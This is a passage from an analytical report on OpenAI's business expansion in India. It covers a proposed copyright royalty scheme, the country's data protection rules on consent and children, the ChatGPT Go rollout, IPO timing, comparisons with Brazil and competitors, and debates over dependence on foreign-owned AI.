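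The Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* (2025) reported that developers would pay royalties only once they made money from a model. The committee wanted a government-appointed panel to set the royalty as a flat percentage of a developer's worldwide revenue from such models. The committee also wanted companies to pay royalties on models they had already trained and sold.

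A single non-profit organisation would collect the money and pass it to bodies representing each type of work, such as books or music, which would pay the creators. Dividing the money fairly would be difficult because nobody can measure how much one article contributed to a model. Payments would have to depend on a rough measure, such as a publisher's output or readership.

Technology companies had asked for a free exception for text and data mining, while creators preferred to negotiate voluntary licences, according to the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025). The plan gave neither group what it wanted, and Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's main association, formally dissented from it. A guaranteed payment may be better than a right to refuse for a small publisher that could never negotiate with OpenAI, but a large one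 like ANI might get more from its own deal.

Bansal's ruling is at odds with the committee's plan, as Thyagarajan noted in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. If training is already fair dealing, developers owe nothing under current law. The judge also thought it would be uneconomic to build a model if training required licences from many sources. That objection is weaker against the committee's plan, which would replace those licences with a single one.

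The department gave the public 30 days to comment. A year later the plan still seems to be a proposal, and Parliament would probably have to amend the Copyright Act to put it into effect.

The cost to OpenAI would depend on the royalty rate, which the committee didn't set, and even more on which revenue counts. A 1% royalty on worldwide revenue would be $200 million a year, based on OpenAI's 2025 annualized revenue of $20 billion. The same rate on Indian revenue would be only about $2.5 million a year, even if 5 million Indians paid full price for Go. OpenAI would have good reason to fight a royalty on worldwide revenue but could easily accept one on Indian revenue.

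### Consent to use personal data

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 applies to OpenAI wherever its servers are, because the Act covers companies abroad that process personal data to offer goods or services to people in India. The government published the detailed rules in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months to comply with most of them. Unless that timetable changes, OpenAI's main duties start in mid-May 2027, nearly nine months after it began showing adverts in India.

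The Act requires most companies to get consent before they use someone's data. They have to explain what they want it for, in English or any of India's 22 scheduled languages, and the person must agree through a clear action. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

OpenAI's use of conversations to improve its models may not meet this standard, because users have to opt out, and leaving a setting alone isn't obviously a clear action. Answering a question and training a future model are also different purposes. If OpenAI had to ask Indians to opt in, many would probably ignore the question or refuse, and it would have less training data.

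OpenAI has some possible defences. The Act lets companies continue using data after earlier consent if they send a new notice, which could help with existing users. It also exempts research that doesn't lead to decisions about particular people. OpenAI might cite Bansal's view that training is research, but he was interpreting a different law, and an exemption broad enough to cover commercial training would free AI companies from most of the consent rule.

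### Users under 18

The rules for children will probably affect ChatGPT the most. India treats everyone under 18 as a child, while many European countries let teenagers consent for themselves starting at an age between 13 and 16. OpenAI already requires users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission if they are under 18. The Indian law will also require OpenAI to obtain parental consent that it can verify.

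If a 15-year-old in India gives her real age, a parent will have to identify themselves to OpenAI before it processes her data. OpenAI must then check that this person is an identifiable adult, using reliable details it already has, proof of identity and age, or a digital token from an authorised service such as DigiLocker, the government's online document store.

Many parents could do this in a few minutes, but others don't have the documents online or don't understand what ChatGPT is. Their children could lose access, or claim to be 18 and end up in adult accounts, where they have less protection. OpenAI tries to identify these children by estimating age from how people use ChatGPT, and the Indian rules allow some data processing to confirm that a user isn't a child.

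Companies also may not track children, monitor their behaviour or direct targeted advertising at them. OpenAI already tries not to show adverts to children, so the advertising ban should cost it little revenue. The risk is that it mistakes some children for adults. If 10% of 200 million weekly users were under 18 and OpenAI mistook 5% of them for adults, a million children could see adverts matched to their conversations. Both percentages are assumptions, since OpenAI hasn't published either figure for India.

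The ban on monitoring could affect ChatGPT itself. ChatGPT can remember what a student found difficult last week and use it to explain today's homework, which might count as tracking, a term the Act doesn't define. OpenAI could turn memory off for Indian teenagers, but this would make ChatGPT a worse tutor. Schools and universities are exempt when they monitor children for teaching or safety, so they may be able to allow features that OpenAI can't offer the same student at home.

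The government can also lower the age limit for a service if it is satisfied that the service handles children's data in a "verifiably safe" way. OpenAI has a strong incentive to seek a lower limit for ChatGPT because so many of its users in India are students.

### Fines and the power to block

The largest fines are small for a company of OpenAI's size:

| Breach | Maximum fine in rupees | In dollars |
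|---|---|---|
| Failing to take reasonable security measures | 2.5 billion | $26 million |
| Failing to report a data breach | 2 billion | $21 million |
| Breaking the rules on children's data | 2 billion | $21 million |
| Breaking the extra rules for major data users | 1.5 billion | $16 million |
| Most other breaches, including of the consent rules | 500 million | $5 million |

The European Union can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide revenue for serious data protection breaches, or $800 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. India's maximum fine for mishandling children's data is about a fortieth of that.

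The government can also block a company's service in India if the Data Protection Board, the new regulator, has fined the company at least twice and advises that blocking would be in the public interest. The government would be reluctant to block a service as popular as ChatGPT, but the threat alone would give officials a lot of influence over OpenAI.

The government can also impose extra rules on companies that handle large amounts of data or sensitive data. These companies must have a data protection officer based in India and yearly audits, and may have to keep certain data in the country. OpenAI is an obvious candidate for these rules. If the government included ChatGPT conversations in that data, OpenAI would have to store all Indian users' conversations in India, which it now promises to do only for some business and university customers.

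## What the expansion shows about strategy in India and the Global South

OpenAI's conduct in India looks most like an attempt to win a huge audience cheaply and then earn money from businesses and advertisers. The company also launched a cheap subscription in India first and was selling it worldwide five months later. The evidence that India has become an ally in what OpenAI calls "democratic AI" is much weaker, because OpenAI hasn't announced any broad agreement with the Indian government. OpenAI is doing many of the same things in Brazil, apart from the data centre.

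### User growth before a stock market listing

Journalists have linked OpenAI's growth abroad to its plan to sell shares to the public, including in an August report on ChatGPT adverts in India. In January, RTÉ's *OpenAI seeks to increase global AI use in everyday life*, a report on the company's deals with governments, mentioned a possible listing worth up to $1 trillion. Investors buy shares for future income, and a fast-growing audience suggests there will be some, even if few people pay today.

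India matters a lot to ChatGPT's growth, since it probably accounted for nearly a third of the users it gained between February and November 2026. The free year of ChatGPT Go, which OpenAI gave even to Indians who were already paying, also fits this reading.

OpenAI has changed the timing of its planned listing several times. It filed confidentially for an IPO in 2026, when CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put its value at $852 billion. In August, Friar told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026). Ma's *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026) reported that Altman ruled out 2026 the next month, citing the work still needed on safety. By 1 December, the target was the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half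 of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

That timetable makes the listing a poor explanation for the data centre. The first Tata site probably won't open before about July 2027, too late to add users before the listing. Announcing it might still impress investors, but they would also see that OpenAI had committed to years of rent.

Investors may not care much about users who don't pay, either. Dina reported that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on revenue by August with a far smaller consumer audience, and that OpenAI's losses were widening. OpenAI then cut the amount it wanted to raise from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because investors showed less interest than it had expected. The news came about a month after OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users. The weak interest could have many causes, but it suggests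 that OpenAI now needs revenue from India more than it needs another hundred million free users there.

### ChatGPT Go as a trial for other countries

Some people see India as OpenAI's testing ground. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, a post on his programming blog, Willison (2026) described ChatGPT Go as a plan that OpenAI "first trialed in India". OpenAI similarly wrote in *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026) that early demand had helped inform its decision to sell the plan everywhere.

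Go spread quickly:

- **August 2025:** India.
- **September 2025:** Indonesia.
- **9 October 2025:** 16 more Asian countries, for a total of 18.
- **16 January 2026:** everywhere ChatGPT operates, including the United States. By then Go had already reached 170 countries besides India.

OpenAI brought its cheap ChatGPT Go plan to other Asian countries much faster than the easy payment options that helped it sell in India. It started in India because people there were taking up AI quickly and could pay in rupees through UPI, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT Go plan to 16 new Asian countries* (2025). Few other countries had a payment system as convenient. When the plan expanded in October 2025, users in Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam, the Philippines and Pakistan could pay in local currency. Users in the other countries paid about $5 in US dollars, with the final cost depending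 on local taxes, as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's affordable ChatGPT Go plan expands to 16 new countries in Asia* reported. Vietnamese users couldn't pay through MoMo, a popular mobile wallet, until October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

The price changed too. Americans pay nearly twice as much as Indians for Go, but the gap in incomes is far larger. Go is cheap for software, but a year of it costs nearly 2% of India's GDP per person, compared with about 0.1% of America's.

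OpenAI also changed how Go makes money. When it launched the plan worldwide, it announced that it would soon test adverts on Go in the United States. Go had no adverts when Indians bought it in 2025, but a year later the plan had adverts in India too.

If India was a trial for Go, it was very short. OpenAI took Go to Indonesia about a month after the Indian launch, when it could know how many people had signed up but not how many would stay. It then made Go free in India in November, so before the worldwide launch in January it could learn little about how many new subscribers would keep paying 399 rupees.

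OpenAI probably moved quickly because of competition. Google launched a similarly priced plan, AI Plus, in Indonesia in September 2025 and had expanded it to more than 40 countries by mid-October, according to Design Compass' *ChatGPT GO expands to 16 Asian countries* (2025). OpenAI would have lost ground if it had waited a year for Indian renewal figures.

OpenAI can learn more from the free year than from the original launch. Since November, it has been able to see how many people start paying after twelve free months, and it could use that number to decide whether to make the same offer in other countries.

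The theory that OpenAI uses India as a testing ground fits Go and may fit voice, since OpenAI is studying how Indians mix languages when they speak, but it doesn't fit the company's products in general. OpenAI launched adverts in 40 other countries before India, and it launched local processing in India, Japan and Australia on the same day.

### Software for businesses and developers

Raji described India as a business market as well as a consumer one. He told Business Standard that OpenAI wanted to connect three groups of customers: ChatGPT users, businesses, and developers. Developers would build products for Indian users, and businesses would reach more consumers.

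A travel company could build a booking assistant with OpenAI's API and then advertise it in ChatGPT to people planning holidays. OpenAI would earn money from the company twice, through API fees and advertising, without charging the traveller. Such advertising would let OpenAI make money from students who can't afford ChatGPT Go, giving it a reason to keep adding them.

OpenAI's staffing fits this plan. Most of its Indian vacancies are in sales or technical support for customers, and Rediff reported that Misra moved from policy to business development in November. Local processing is aimed entirely at businesses.

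The results are harder to judge. According to EconoTimes, Singh said Indian businesses were moving from pilots and demonstrations to using AI in everyday operations, but he gave no number of customers or projects. He also said trust, security and confidence in the financial return affected whether businesses adopted AI.

Codex offers somewhat firmer evidence because OpenAI has also published growth figures for Brazil. Weekly Codex users in Brazil grew more than elevenfold between the start of 2026 and late August, according to OpenAI (2026). In India, they grew 27-fold by late May. The comparison with Brazil suggests that India's growth was more than a general rise in Codex use, but it doesn't show which country has more users.

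OpenAI ranks Brazil second in the world by number of developers using the API. Raji called India "one of" the largest developer markets, so India could rank first, or it could rank below Brazil despite having many more programmers.

### India and "democratic AI"

The idea of India as a political ally comes from OpenAI. When the company announced OpenAI for India, Altman said the country could help shape "how democratic AI is adopted at scale", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI for India* (2026).

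OpenAI (2025) had already used the phrase in May 2025 to launch OpenAI for Countries, a programme of partnerships outside the United States. It defined democratic AI as AI that protects long-standing democratic principles. Its examples were people's freedom to choose how they use AI, a free market with real competition, and preventing governments from using AI to amass control. OpenAI offered this as an alternative to AI from authoritarian states and said the best way to advance it was to work closely with the US government.

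Under the programme, OpenAI would help a country build data centres, offer its citizens a customised ChatGPT, work on security and raise a fund for start-ups. Partner countries would invest in Stargate projects elsewhere, "and thus in continued US-led AI leadership".

The United Arab Emirates made the first deal. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi and Emirati investment in Stargate's American infrastructure. The UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies, so "democratic" can't refer to how a partner is governed. In practice, it seems to mean choosing American technology over Chinese technology.

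India, the world's most populous democracy, was not among the 11 partner countries in OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang*, published in January 2026. Those countries had a combined population of more than 350 million and a combined GDP of about $15.4 trillion, or roughly $44,000 per person, about 16 times India's level. Only Argentina was clearly a middle-income country.

India may be absent from the list only because OpenAI for India came a month later. Its lack of a government agreement isn't unusual. The Australian programme is built around NEXTDC, a data centre company, much as the Indian one is built around Tata.

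India looks like a large customer that wants to keep its options open. It hasn't promised OpenAI anything an ally might be expected to promise. The published terms don't include Indian investment in American data centres or any commitment to prefer American models. The Indian government is paying for domestic models and welcoming several competing foreign companies, and both the United States and China supported its summit declaration.

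### Growth in Africa and poorer countries

OpenAI presents India as part of a wider spread of AI to poorer countries. On 30 June 2026 it reported that the number of weekly ChatGPT users had grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia and in countries that score low on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of life expectancy, schooling and income.

These comparisons show how much each region's user count has changed since July 2023, but OpenAI did not give the counts themselves. This makes small audiences look impressive. Suppose one region grows from 1 million users to 20 million while another grows from 50 million to 250 million. The first has grown 20-fold and the second only fivefold, but the second has added more than ten times as many people and widened its lead.

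Some countries where use is growing fast still ranked low in messages per inhabitant in early 2026. Haiti climbed nine places but reached only 82nd, and Tanzania rose from 102nd to 96th, according to OpenAI. Japan and Austria were also among the ten biggest climbers, so the gains weren't limited to poor countries.

The United Nations classes India's human development as medium rather than low, so India's new users can't explain the growth in low-scoring countries, though they probably explain a lot of the growth in Asia.

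The figures also leave out users under 18, an age group that makes up nearly half of Africa's population. According to OpenAI (2026), OpenAI Signals excludes people who have opted out of letting the company train on their conversations. ChatGPT may therefore have more African users than the data capture, but these exclusions don't show whether growth was faster or slower than reported.

In the June data, Burmese, Uzbek and Kazakh had the largest percentage increases in their share of ChatGPT's users. For this comparison, OpenAI included only languages with at least a million active users. A million people using ChatGPT mainly in Burmese is a substantial audience, though tiny compared with India's.

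OpenAI's claims about how well poorer countries use AI need similar care. In the January report on the capability overhang, Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use of ChatGPT's reasoning, ahead of many richer countries. These rankings, like India's on the same measure, cover only ChatGPT Plus subscribers, so a few thousand programmers in Lahore could put Pakistan near the top.

### Is India a model or an exception?

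Brazil is the best comparison because OpenAI has expanded there on a similar schedule. *OpenAI lays groundwork to compete in Brazil* (Braun, 2026) reports that the company began building a Brazilian team in August 2025, the month it launched Go in India, and opened its business operation in São Paulo on 17 August 2026. Argentina is also a useful comparison because it is the only clearly middle-income country on OpenAI's January list.

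| | India | Brazil | Argentina |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT audience | Largest in the world by weekly users | Among the top three | Nearly one in five people weekly |
| OpenAI's local presence | Delhi, Mumbai and Bengaluru | São Paulo | None mentioned in the January list |
| Data centre | 100-megawatt lease from Tata | None in the August announcement | New capacity planned |
| Public sector | Licences for teachers and colleges | Memorandum with the city of São Paulo | Support for modernising public services |

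OpenAI's expansion in Brazil closely resembles its expansion in India. It is giving ChatGPT Edu accounts to an elite technical institute in Brazil, training small-business owners and looking for engineers to help companies use its models. Its Brazilian customers include the banks Itaú Unibanco and Nubank. Its audience in Brazil has nearly doubled in a year, and 35% of Brazilians' messages concern work, the same share as in earlier data from India.

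Brazil is ahead of India in some ways. OpenAI has a memorandum with São Paulo's municipal technology company, Prodam, to bring AI into public administration, while its promised partnerships with the Indian government haven't gone beyond education. OpenAI also reported that ChatGPT Enterprise licences in Brazil had grown fivefold in a year and that the country was among its ten largest markets by number of business customers. It doesn't seem to have published either figure for India. But OpenAI was still looking for someone to run its Brazilian business in August, two months after announcing Singh for India.

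The data centre is the clearest difference between the two countries, but OpenAI has made the same kind of deal in rich countries too. In Norway, it is the first customer of a 230-megawatt site that two other companies, Nscale and Aker, are due to own, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway*.

Smaller countries can get deals that would be far too expensive in India. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership to offer ChatGPT Plus to every citizen of Malta, which has about as many people as TCS has employees. The education programme also works with the governments of countries much smaller than India, including Jordan, Kazakhstan, and Trinidad and Tobago. Singapore joined in May (OpenAI, 2026).

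India is a reasonable model for how OpenAI enters a large middle-income country. The company builds an audience with a free or cheap plan, hires a sales team, and works through local companies and well-known universities. But India is a poor guide to what a country like Tanzania can expect, because India has a billion-person domestic market, a huge software industry and a conglomerate that can finance a data centre. A country with none of these may get ChatGPT Go and adverts but no office or local servers.

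### Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon in India

Anthropic opened its Bengaluru office in the same week that OpenAI announced its Indian programme. Entrepreneur India's *OpenAI's India Gambit* (2026) found the two companies' plans very similar, as both included local partnerships, new offices and work with educational institutions. Anthropic also formed partnerships in agriculture.

Braun reported that Anthropic still had no local operation in Brazil in August and was selling there through partners. Anthropic depends much less than OpenAI on a mass consumer audience, so its decision to open in Bengaluru first suggests that India's programmers and IT companies would attract even an AI company without ChatGPT's huge number of users.

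The big cloud companies are spending far more. India's government listed these commitments from Google and Amazon around the summit, and Entrepreneur India reported Microsoft's. The dollar amounts for Google and Amazon are rough conversions.

| Company | Announced plan in India | Advantage over OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.25 trillion rupees ($14 billion) for an AI hub | Android phones and the Jio partnership |
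| Microsoft | $17.5 billion | Office software that businesses already use |
| Amazon | 2.9 trillion rupees ($33 billion) by 2030 | A large cloud business |
| Anthropic | Office in Bengaluru | None in infrastructure |
| OpenAI | 100-megawatt lease, cost undisclosed | |

The amounts aren't directly comparable because they cover different periods and Amazon's total includes its shopping and delivery business. Companies also tend to announce the largest total they can defend, which may include spending they had already planned.

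Microsoft has said it will invest $50 billion in AI across the Global South by 2030. The Indian conglomerate Reliance has promised more for India alone, about $110 billion over seven years. It planned to open its first 120 megawatts of data centre capacity in 2026, more than OpenAI's firm commitment to Tata.

OpenAI is unusual in having such a large direct audience in India but so little infrastructure of its own. Google also has a huge consumer audience there, but it controls Android and is building a data centre. OpenAI depends on Tata for its future data-centre space, on IT companies to reach many of their clients, and on Google's and Apple's app stores to reach people on their phones.

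Relying on partners saves OpenAI a great deal of money. Amazon was running OpenAI's models in Indian data centres months before OpenAI offered local processing itself, so some of Amazon's investment also helps OpenAI. The disadvantage is that most of OpenAI's partners have other options, since Amazon and TCS also work with Anthropic, and Reliance works with Google.

### Who benefits from AI that others own?

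Critics argue that poorer countries provide AI companies with users and data while the ownership and profits stay abroad. The best-known Indian version of this argument comes from Mukesh Ambani, the head of Reliance, who said around the time of the summit that India "cannot afford to rent intelligence". He has an interest in saying so, since Reliance wants to sell Indian computing. His companies also use foreign AI. JioHotstar uses OpenAI's models, and Jio gives its customers Google's.

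Richer countries have the same worry. The Decoder observed in *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure* that OpenAI's proposals for Europe gave the continent no clear role except as a market and infrastructure provider for American-led AI.

The best evidence for the criticism is the control that OpenAI and the US government hold. OpenAI owns the models and does nearly all of its research outside India, and the US government can restrict what it offers there, as the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June showed. In its founding statement for OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI linked the programme to American leadership in AI. India also relies on OpenAI for much of what it knows about its citizens' use of ChatGPT, and OpenAI decides whether to publish counts or only rankings.

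The argument about data is weaker but has some force. OpenAI can use conversations on the free and Go plans to improve its models unless users opt out, and mixed Hindi and English speech is valuable to a company trying to build a voice assistant. Indian users aren't paid for this, but they get a service in return, and nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how much their conversations have improved its models.

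The claim about profits doesn't fit the present very well. OpenAI is losing money, and its investors have been paying for Indians to use ChatGPT for free. Even if 5% of 200 million Indian users paid full price for Go, OpenAI would receive only about $500 million a year before costs. TCS's AI revenue was running at $3.1 billion a year in September, about six times as much. Most of TCS's clients are abroad, and its figure includes work with models other than OpenAI's, but TCS still shows that an Indian company can earn a lot from AI it doesn't own.

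However, that money mostly goes to TCS's shareholders and employees, not to a student in Odisha whose conversations help train ChatGPT. The balance could also change if OpenAI later raises its prices or sells much more advertising. Critics' warnings about India's future bargaining power are more convincing than their descriptions of a flow of profits that doesn't exist yet.

OpenAI argues that local infrastructure gives countries more control. "Infrastructure is destiny," its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said at a forum in Malaysia. He argued that OpenAI for Countries would help nations determine their own future in AI, and that most still could not afford to build a homegrown competitor (Fortune, 2025).

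Kwon is probably right about the most advanced models. But instead of competing with OpenAI or renting from it, countries can adapt models that anyone may download, or pay for smaller ones that do a few important jobs well in local languages. India is trying the second approach with Sarvam and others. Kwon's argument also supports owning a data centre more than it supports renting one to OpenAI.

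George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs OpenAI for Countries, warned in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) that countries that use AI too little could fall behind in ways that would be hard to reverse. On this view, India should worry more about underusing foreign AI than about depending on it.

Osborne's evidence is thin. OpenAI's January report cites a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 businesses, in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. The workers estimated their own savings, and people with tasks that suit AI would naturally use more of its features. The survey is some evidence that skilled use helps a worker, but it can't show that a country will fall permanently behind.

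In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI also promises to adapt its models to each country, so that they speak in local languages and accents, respect local laws and reflect cultural norms. This would make ChatGPT more useful in India, but OpenAI would still decide which norms to reflect and how.

Indian officials have mostly answered the criticism by welcoming the investment and trying to get more benefit from it for India. At the summit, the IT minister expected more than $200 billion of AI-related investment within two years and pointed to India's digital public systems as a foundation for it. Modi wanted foreign companies to develop their products in India as well as sell them there. The government is also funding Indian models, and its advisers have proposed a royalty on AI companies' worldwide revenue, which would give Indian writers and publishers a share even if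 the companies stayed American.

India can take this approach because so many companies want to do business there. A bank in Mumbai that dislikes OpenAI's terms can move to Claude or Gemini, and TCS makes money by helping clients choose. This competition reduces India's dependence on OpenAI, but the bank would still be buying from an American company.
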